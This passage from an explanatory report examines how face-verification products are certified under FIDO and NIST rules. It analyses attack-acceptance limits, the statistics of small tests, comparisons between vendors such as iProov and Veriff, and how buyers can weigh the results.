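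iBeta's accreditation can mislead in a similar way. The laboratory holds accreditation from a programme run by NIST, which covers its competence to carry out this kind of test. It doesn't mean that NIST has examined or approved Amazon's product.

### FIDO's Face Verification certificate

The FIDO Alliance builds on the ISO/IEC method and adds pass marks. Its Face Verification programme covers services that compare a selfie with the portrait in an identity document. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and the Alliance decides whether to certify it. When the programme launched, the Alliance had accredited two laboratories, Ingenium Biometrics and TÜV Informationstechnik. The current rules appear to be version 4.1, from January 2025, which the Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed as active in August 2026.

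| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers for FAR and FRR | 25 | 100 |
| FAR limit in the laboratory | 1% | 0.033% |
| FRR limit, photographed document | 7% | 7% |
| FRR limit, portrait read from a chip | 7% | 5% |
| People copied for attacks | 15 | 15 |
| IAPAR limit for each of 14 species | 7% | 7% |
| IAPAR limit for all attacks together | 4% | 4% |

The attack requirements are identical at the two levels, so a Level 2 certificate is no better evidence about masks than a Level 1 certificate. But in FIDO's programme for phones and other devices, the permitted rate of successful attacks falls from 15% at level 1 to 7% at level 2, and at iBeta a higher level means harder attacks. A buyer who sees "Level 2" on a product page therefore needs to know which programme it refers to.

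Part of the evidence on strangers comes from the vendor. At Level 1, the laboratory tests 25 volunteers, which is enough to show only that the FAR is below 1 in 100. The vendor must also attest to a FAR of 1 in 10,000 or better, at an FRR of no more than 5%, and support the claim with its own test data. That limit is a hundred times stricter than the laboratory's. At Level 2, the laboratory's limit is about 1 in 3,000, so the vendor's is only about three times stricter. The rules' table of requirements makes the vendor's claim mandatory at Level 2, but a later passage calls it optional.

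The laboratory reads the vendor's report and checks that the average FAR across its own bootstrap samples does not exceed the attested rate. With 25 volunteers making ten transactions each, and each transaction compared with 24 other people's references, the laboratory has 6,000 comparisons. A single false acceptance would give a rate of 1 in 6,000, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 passes only if the laboratory sees none.

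A test with 25 people is too small to catch many false claims. Suppose the matcher's true FAR is 1 in 1,000, ten times worse than attested, and that one person's selfies either always or never match another's reference. The test has 600 such combinations, and there is a 55% chance that none of them match. With the 100 volunteers of Level 2 there are 9,900 combinations, and a matcher that poor would almost never pass.

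The rules on attacks are loosely worded too. They require fewer than 4% of attacks to be accepted overall, but an explanatory note allows 84 acceptances in 2,100, which is exactly 4%.

Three other limits affect what the certificate proves:

- **Injection attacks.** The laboratory only checks the vendor's description of its defences. The FIDO Alliance writes that future drafts may include penetration tests, in which the laboratory would try to break in. Separate tests now exist. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta tests against a European standard and that an ISO/IEC standard should follow in 2027.
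- **Differences between groups.** In Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability*, the biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers describes the programme as measuring matching and liveness, and the article adds bias as a third requirement. In version 4.1 the bias evaluation is optional. It needs 245 volunteers and compares only false rejections, so it can't show whether attacks on some groups succeed more often.
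- **Disclosure.** The laboratory may not release its report to anyone but the vendor and the FIDO Alliance. Under the policy of the FIDO Alliance (2024), certificates include the IAPAR level and the test environment, but the public list, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products*, gives one IAPAR per product and no results by species.

### What NIST requires

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set requirements for the online identity services that US federal agencies use, and other organisations may adopt them voluntarily. One volume covers identity proofing, the check on a person who opens an account. Another (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) covers authentication, the check on a person who returns to that account. The attack limit is a requirement ("shall") in one volume and a recommendation ("should") in the other.

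| | Identity proofing | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| FMR | 1 in 10,000 or better (shall) | 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group (shall) |
| False non-match rate | 1 in 100 or better (shall) | Under 5% (should) |
| PAD for faces | Shall, for remote checks | Shall |
| IAPAR | Under 0.07 (shall) | Under 0.07 (should) |
| PAD testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Shall | Should |

For identity proofing, independent bodies such as accredited laboratories must periodically test both the matcher and the attack detection. The provider must also assess its biometrics in conditions "substantially similar" to real use, including the devices it expects customers to have. A letter about one Samsung phone doesn't meet the second requirement if the service's customers use many models.

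NIST also requires that no group's error rate be more than 25% worse than the overall rate, so with an overall FMR of 0.0001, the limit for each group is 0.000125. Providers must publish at least a summary of their performance results, but it is unclear from the wording whether those include the attack results.

Neither volume specifies how many attacks, species or copied people a test of the 0.07 limit must include. A test of 15 printed photographs with none accepted gives an IAPAR of 0%, but few people would consider it adequate. FIDO's rules are much more specific about these numbers. However, a FIDO certificate doesn't show that a service meets NIST's other requirements. FIDO's laboratory test doesn't establish a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and it allows an FRR several times higher than NIST's 1% limit for single comparisons.

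NIST goes further than FIDO on injection attacks in identity proofing. Providers must use technical controls to check that the picture comes from a genuine sensor, for instance by detecting virtual cameras, and must analyse all submitted media for signs of manipulation. They must also test automated image analysis on forged and genuine media and give the miss rates to client organisations that ask. NIST sets no maximum miss rate. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that trust service providers in Europe have until the end of 2026 for tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching.

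Temoshok and colleagues allow biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone, because the FMR "does not account for active impersonation attacks" and a face isn't a secret. They also limit retries. A service with adequate PAD may allow ten consecutive failures before imposing delays, and 100 before it must turn off biometric log-in. Without PAD, the limits are five and 50.

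Those limits work well against strangers. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a stranger with 100 independent tries has about a 1% chance of getting in. If an attacker's mask works 7% of the time, they would have a 52% chance of getting in within ten independent tries and would almost certainly succeed within 100. Repeated tries with one mask are less independent than this calculation assumes. The main protection against this attacker is that they also need the victim's phone.

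### Is 7% too lax?

Critics object that a 7% limit on accepted attacks is too lax to count as a security standard. It is 700 times the rate at which NIST allows systems to accept strangers, although a fraudster with a photograph of the victim is the more serious threat. NIST's previous guidelines recommended stopping at least 90% of each type of attack. Critics of that figure proposed accepting no more than 0.1%, measured on at least 1,000 attacks, while refusing no more than 5% of real users.

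The limits have come down since then but remain far above 0.1%. A 2018 draft of the FIDO Alliance's rules required an attack rate below 20% for most species and allowed up to 50% for the rest. The Alliance cut the limit to 7% in 2020, added a 15% tier for devices in 2021, and set the 4% overall limit for selfie checks in 2024.

FIDO's defence is that vendors "will target much stricter" rates than the 7% limit, because a product right at the limit could fail by chance. A vendor that wants to be confident of passing does need a much lower rate, and how much lower depends on how strongly the results cluster by attack item. Suppose a product has the same true acceptance rate for all 14 species. For a 95% chance of passing, that rate must be no more than about 2.8% if every transaction is independent, or about 0.6% if each item either always works or never does.

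The argument is weaker for a product that is weak against only one species. A product that accepts paper masks 7% of the time and stops every other attack passes about half the time. If it passes with ten accepted masks, its acceptance rate across all 2,100 attacks is about 0.5%. A product that accepted one attack from each of ten species would have the same pooled rate, so a buyer can't tell the two apart unless the vendor releases the full report.

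The other part of the defence is that larger tests take much more work. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks with no successes, so the 1,000 that critics proposed wouldn't be enough. For 14 species, that is 42,000 attacks. At 30 seconds each, the longest a transaction should take, somebody would spend 350 hours holding items up to a camera, compared with 17.5 hours for FIDO's 2,100 attacks. The laboratory would also need many more than 15 people to copy. FIDO already reduced the laboratory's work in 2021, when it cut the number of people from 25 to 15 while raising the number of level B species from six to eight. Assuming six level A species throughout, this reduced the items to make from 300 to 210.

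A limit of 2 acceptances in 150 would take the laboratory the same work as a limit of 10, so cost doesn't explain the higher limit. But a limit of 2 would fail more good products. Even with independent transactions, a product that truly accepts 0.5% of every species would fail about 44% of the time, because it could exceed the limit on any of the 14 species. A limit of 10 makes such failures less likely, but it also lets some much weaker products pass.

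The critics are right that a 7% acceptance rate would be poor security for an account protected only by face recognition. FIDO is right that a test of this size can't enforce 0.1%. A larger test would narrow the gap, and so would publishing the existing counts for each species, which would take almost no extra work. A buyer could then see whether a product's ten acceptances all came from paper masks or from several species.

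## How can results from different vendors be compared?

Two entries in the FIDO Alliance's public register look easy to compare. iProov and Veriff, another identity verification company, both took the Alliance's Face Verification test at the same laboratory, Ingenium Biometrics, and both tests compared selfies with photographed identity documents.

| | iProov Dynamic Liveness 9.0.3 | Veriff Full Auto, version 1 |
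|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 |
| Version of the requirements | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| FAR | 0.021% | 0.001% |
| FRR | 0.14% | 0.81% |
| IAPAR | 0.00% | 0.90% |
| Phones named | None | iPhone 16, Samsung Galaxy S25 |
| Certificate expires | January 2028 | November 2029 |

iProov accepted fewer attacks and refused fewer rightful users, and Veriff accepted fewer strangers. Before reading anything into that, it helps to know how many events lie behind each percentage. The register doesn't print counts, but a reader can work most of them out.

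### From percentages back to counts

The rules call for 2,100 attacks, so Veriff's 0.90% is 19 accepted attacks. iProov's 0.00% has to be none, because a single acceptance would appear as 0.05%. However, iProov took its test under an older version of the rules, the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024). One passage in that version counts five transactions per person instead of the current ten, which would halve the total to 1,050 attacks. But Candour, which was certified under the same version, has an IAPAR of 1.76%, which matches 37 out of 2,100 and no whole number out of 1,050.

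A Level 1 test needs only 25 people with ten transactions each, so a single refusal of a rightful user would give a rate of 0.4%. iProov's rate was lower, at 0.14%, but not zero, so the laboratory must have tested more people than the minimum. One refusal in 700 transactions, or ten each for 70 people, would give 0.14%. With 70 people, the FAR of 0.021% would be 10 false acceptances in 48,300 comparisons. The figure of 70 is a guess, but it fits both rates, and it means the two tests were probably closer in size than "Level 1" and "Level 2" suggest.

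Veriff's false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.001% amounts to about one false acceptance in the 99,000 comparisons that 100 people produce. Its false rejection rate (FRR) amounts to eight or nine refusals in roughly a thousand transactions.

### What could explain the differences

iProov's matcher made ten false acceptances and Veriff's made one, but this may not mean that Veriff's matcher is better. Each volunteer made ten transactions, so one person whose ten selfies all matched one other volunteer's document would account for iProov's whole figure. Similarly, the FAR of 0.33% on Aware's Level 1 certificate is exactly one pair of people in the 300 pairs that 25 volunteers make. Candour's FAR is 0.00%, so one look-alike among Aware's recruits could explain the entire difference between the two.

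Different match thresholds could also explain the results. A looser threshold raises the FAR and lowers the FRR, which is the pattern in iProov's results, and a vendor that wants to pass Level 2 has a reason to set a stricter one. Chance could also explain the gap in FRR. If the two services were equally good and every transaction independent, a split as lopsided as one refusal against nine in iProov's favour would still occur about one time in 20. Refusals also cluster, because somebody with a poor document photo may fail all ten times.

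The difference in IAPAR is harder to dismiss, because the attack rules are the same at both levels. A stricter match threshold can't let more attacks in, so if Veriff's matcher is the stricter one, loosening it to iProov's FAR could only add to Veriff's 19. Veriff may have set its PAD more leniently, but the certificates give no BPCER, so outsiders can't check this.

How likely chance is to produce 19 successes in one test and none in the other depends on how many attack items the successes came from. Suppose again that the services were equally good. If 19 different items each succeeded once, the chance that all 19 were in Veriff's test is about 1 in 500,000. If one item succeeded ten times and another nine times, the chance that both were in Veriff's test is 1 in 4. The certificate doesn't give enough detail to tell these cases apart.

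The FIDO Alliance also has the laboratory tailor four of the eight harder attack species to the product under test, so iProov and Veriff probably didn't face the same 14 species. Their certificates expire almost 22 months apart. If the certificates run for equal periods, Veriff's test came nearly two years later and may have included newer deepfake tools. iProov's certificate doesn't list any phones.

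Veriff's 19 acceptances against iProov's none are some evidence that iProov is better at rejecting attacks. They don't establish a ranking, because the attacks, the date and probably the phones differed as well as the product. The totals also don't give the acceptance rate for the worst species, which is the figure a buyer most wants. Under the limit of ten acceptances per species, Veriff's rate for its worst species could be anywhere from 1.3% to 6.7%. With no acceptances in 150 attempts, iProov's true rate for any species could still be 2%, so the two ranges overlap.

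### What a fair comparison needs

| Condition | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The same attacks and the same people | Crediting a vendor for having faced easier fakes |
| Thresholds set to the same measured error rate | Mistaking a strict setting for a better product |
| Results for each species | Hiding a weakness against masks behind hundreds of failed prints |
| The same component, or the full system in both cases | Setting the misses of one vendor's PAD against another vendor's complete service |
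| The same counting rules | Rewarding a product for crashes, or comparing attempts with transactions |
| Confidence limits | Treating one lucky miss as a lead |
| Dated versions | Comparing this year's release with a rival's release from two years ago |

Testing products on the same attacks gives stronger evidence of a difference between them without requiring a larger test. Suppose two products each face 200 attacks, and the first misses 12 while the second misses 6. If the attacks were different, this is weak evidence that the second is better, because two equally good products would produce a split at least that favourable to the second about 12% of the time. If the attacks were the same, the tester can compare the results attack by attack. If the six attacks that fooled the second product also fooled the first, the products disagreed on only six attacks, all in the second's favour. If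 the products were equally good, all six would favour the second about 1.6% of the time.

To align thresholds across vendors, the tester has to set each one from scores on real faces, or at least report the error rate that the vendor's setting produced. Asking vendors to aim for the same rate isn't enough. In the study by Howard and colleagues, every vendor aimed for a BPCER of 1%, but one reached 44% even in good light.

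A full service is harder to compare across vendors because it has two thresholds, one for the matcher and one for PAD. A vendor can reach an FRR of 3% with a strict matcher and lenient PAD, or with a lenient matcher and strict PAD, and the two configurations would stop different attackers. Comparing IAPAR at the same FAR and FRR for every vendor removes most of the freedom to trade one threshold against the other.

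Tests of different components are easy to confuse because their headline result is often the same, "0%". iBeta (2022) describes FIDO testing as a test of the full system, including matching, whereas its letter on Amazon's liveness check covers only presentation attack detection. The labels in the Homeland Security rally can also mislead. "Active" meant that volunteers used the system live, and Identy.io entered the active track although its press release describes its liveness detection as entirely passive, with no gestures.

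Few published results are broken down by attack species. Northern Point Technology's FIDO certificate gives a partial breakdown, with an IAPAR of 1.11% for the easy attacks at level A and 0.36% for the harder ones at level B. A single pooled rate would have hidden that the easy attacks worked about three times as often.

### How the measure changes the ranking

Even a test that meets every one of these conditions can produce two different winners. NIST's 2023 test gave every PAD algorithm the same pictures and the same rules. Ngan and colleagues still got different rankings from their two summary measures. These are four of the better results for the undisclosed attack called Type 1, with each algorithm's rank in brackets:

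| Algorithm | Attacks missed at 1% BPCER | Real faces flagged at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao Brain, second entry | 7% (1st) | 10.5% (3rd) |
| ID R&D, second entry | 10% (2nd) | 8.2% (2nd) |
| STCON, second entry | 13% (4th) | 34.6% (7th) |
| CyberLink, second entry | 18% (6th) | 20.7% (5th) |

Kakao Brain ranks above ID R&D on the first measure and below it on the second, and STCON and CyberLink also swap places. The rankings change because the two measures put the threshold in different places. NIST's rule for failures isn't the cause, since none of the four failed to process a picture. STCON's algorithm catches 87% of these attacks at a lenient setting, but it scores the rest much like genuine faces, so to catch nearly all of the attacks it must also flag a third of all genuine faces.

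For Type 4 attacks, CyberLink's algorithm led the first ranking, missing 13% of attacks. Aware's first algorithm led the second, flagging 20.0% of real faces against CyberLink's 20.7%. Aware's algorithm also returned no answer for 3.5% of real faces, so under NIST's rule for failures it is counted as missing every attack on the first measure. The two measures had different leaders in eight of NIST's 16 combinations of task and attack type.

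A vendor can usually find a measure that makes its product look good. After the 2024 demonstration, Paravision (2025) announced the lowest combined error rate of any vendor, although four other systems had stopped every attack. A combined rate can be useful, but adding the rates of missed attacks and refused customers assumes that the two errors are equally bad and that half the people in front of the camera are attackers, which is true at almost no bank.

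### Choosing the measure from the costs

A buyer can replace those assumptions with estimates of their own. Let $q$ be the share of checks that are attacks, $L$ the loss when one succeeds, and $c$ the cost of refusing a rightful user, which covers the support call and the customers who give up. The expected cost per check is

$$q \cdot \text{IAPAR} \cdot L + (1-q)\cdot \text{FRR}\cdot c$$

Take two invented vendors and suppose that one tester measured both under the conditions above. Vendor C has an IAPAR of 1% and an FRR of 4%. Vendor D has an IAPAR of 6% and an FRR of 1%. A successful attack costs the bank $2,000 and a refusal costs $10. Over a million checks the costs are:

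| Attacks per million checks | Vendor C | Vendor D |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | $20,000 fraud + $399,600 refusals = $419,600 | $120,000 fraud + $99,900 refusals = $219,900 |
| 10,000 (1%) | $200,000 fraud + $396,000 refusals = $596,000 | $1,200,000 fraud + $99,000 refusals = $1,299,000 |

With few attacks, Vendor D is cheaper by almost half, even though it accepts six times as many of them. With ten times as many attacks, Vendor C costs less than half as much. The two vendors break even where

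$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{c\,(\text{FRR}_C-\text{FRR}_D)}{L\,(\text{IAPAR}_D-\text{IAPAR}_C)} = \frac{10 \times 0.03}{2000 \times 0.05} = 0.003$$

or about one attack in 330 checks. A bank that expects far fewer attacks than that should choose mainly by refusals, which is what NIST's fixed-BPCER ranking approximates. A bank that expects far more should care mainly about missed attacks.

The break-even point is only as accurate as the measurements behind it. If Vendor C's true IAPAR were 4% instead of 1%, a difference that could easily be missed in a small test, the break-even point would move to about one attack in 134 checks. The calculation is worth repeating with the upper confidence limits to see whether the answer changes.

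A bigger problem is that $q$ depends on which vendor the buyer chooses. Fraudsters go where they succeed, so if a bank picks Vendor D because attacks are rare, attacks may become more common. A cautious buyer would use a higher $q$ than last year's in the formula, along with the highest IAPAR of any species.

### Whose results become public

Vendors in the Homeland Security tests can remain anonymous behind aliases, so buyers are more likely to hear about the better results. Biometric Update described Paravision and Idemia as "sufficiently emboldened by their results" to come forward after the 2025 rally. Vendors have claimed seven of the 18 entries, and four of those seven (57%) met the threshold for missed attacks. None of the 11 entries that are still anonymous did, so the rate across all entries was 22%.

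The gap between claimed and anonymous entries is smaller for BPCER, the rate at which a system mistakes genuine users for attacks. Five of the seven claimed entries met the BPCER threshold, compared with five of the 11 anonymous ones.

Aware came forward even though both of its entries missed the threshold for attacks. But even true announcements, such as IDEMIA Public Security's (2026) report that it met "100% of all performance thresholds", together give a flattering picture, because each vendor decides whether to announce its results and picks its best number.

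Chance can also make published results look better than the products are. If 18 equally good products each missed 3% of attacks and were tested on 60 attacks apiece, on average about three would stop every attack by chance, and there is a 96% chance that at least one would. If only the vendors of those three announced their results, buyers would see only perfect scores. FIDO's register has a related bias because it lists the products that passed.

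There are still decent arguments for anonymity. Vendors enter the rally voluntarily, under cooperative research agreements, and some might stay away if a bad result could hurt their sales. Publishing which kind of attack a named live product accepts would also help fraudsters choose a target. And a single test can be narrow. The rally's document track, for example, used identity documents from Maryland and California and found several of its seven systems highly ineffective, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. A company that mainly checks European passports could reasonably object to being named in those results.

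The first argument, that vendors will stay away if they are named, is the weakest of the three. NIST named every developer in its 2023 test and 45 still took part, though they submitted prototypes. It dealt with the second problem by withholding some of the attack types instead of the vendors' names. NIST's choice is better for buyers, who can't use a result without knowing which product it describes. Publishing results under aliases is still better than publishing nothing, because they show how the whole field performed and therefore that the press releases are unrepresentative. The Department plans to name vendors in its third rally, which will show whether they stay away.

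### When the only results available don't match

Most buyers will have a certificate from one vendor, a laboratory letter from another and a press release from a third, but they can still learn something from each result individually. iProov and Veriff both met the same limits on attacks, so a bank that requires only FIDO certification can accept either and choose between them based on price or on which phones its customers own.

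A successful attack is also stronger evidence than a test elsewhere in which every attack failed. If one laboratory got paper masks past a product and another later measured a 0% acceptance rate, the second laboratory may only have used worse masks. The vendor would have to show that the current version rejects the masks that worked.

A very large gap between two vendors can be meaningful even if their products were tested under different conditions. If one vendor's product misses 88% of printouts in one test and another's misses 2% in a different test, lighting and counting rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Almost any difference between the tests could explain a gap between 3% and 1%.

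A vendor's silence is weak evidence, because a company that entered a test and did badly looks exactly like one that never entered. Asking is the only way to tell them apart. These questions would settle most of the uncertainty in this section:

- Which independent tests has the product been through in the last three years, including unpublished ones, and under which aliases?
- May we see the full laboratory report? FIDO's rules let the vendor share it, and it has to include the IAPAR of the most successful species.
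- How many attack items succeeded at least once, and how many attacks produced no answer?
- Which match and PAD thresholds did the laboratory use, and are they the ones we would get by default?
- What were the refusal rates at those same settings, on each phone?
- Which version did the laboratory test, and what has changed since?
- Would you run your product next to a competitor's, on the same people and the same attacks?

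A buyer can run its own trial without waiting for a government test. A trial with 50 consenting staff members and one attack item for each would expose a product that accepts a fifth of the attacks. If a product accepted none of the 50 attacks, its true acceptance rate could still be about 6%, so a trial this size is too small to show which of two good products is better.
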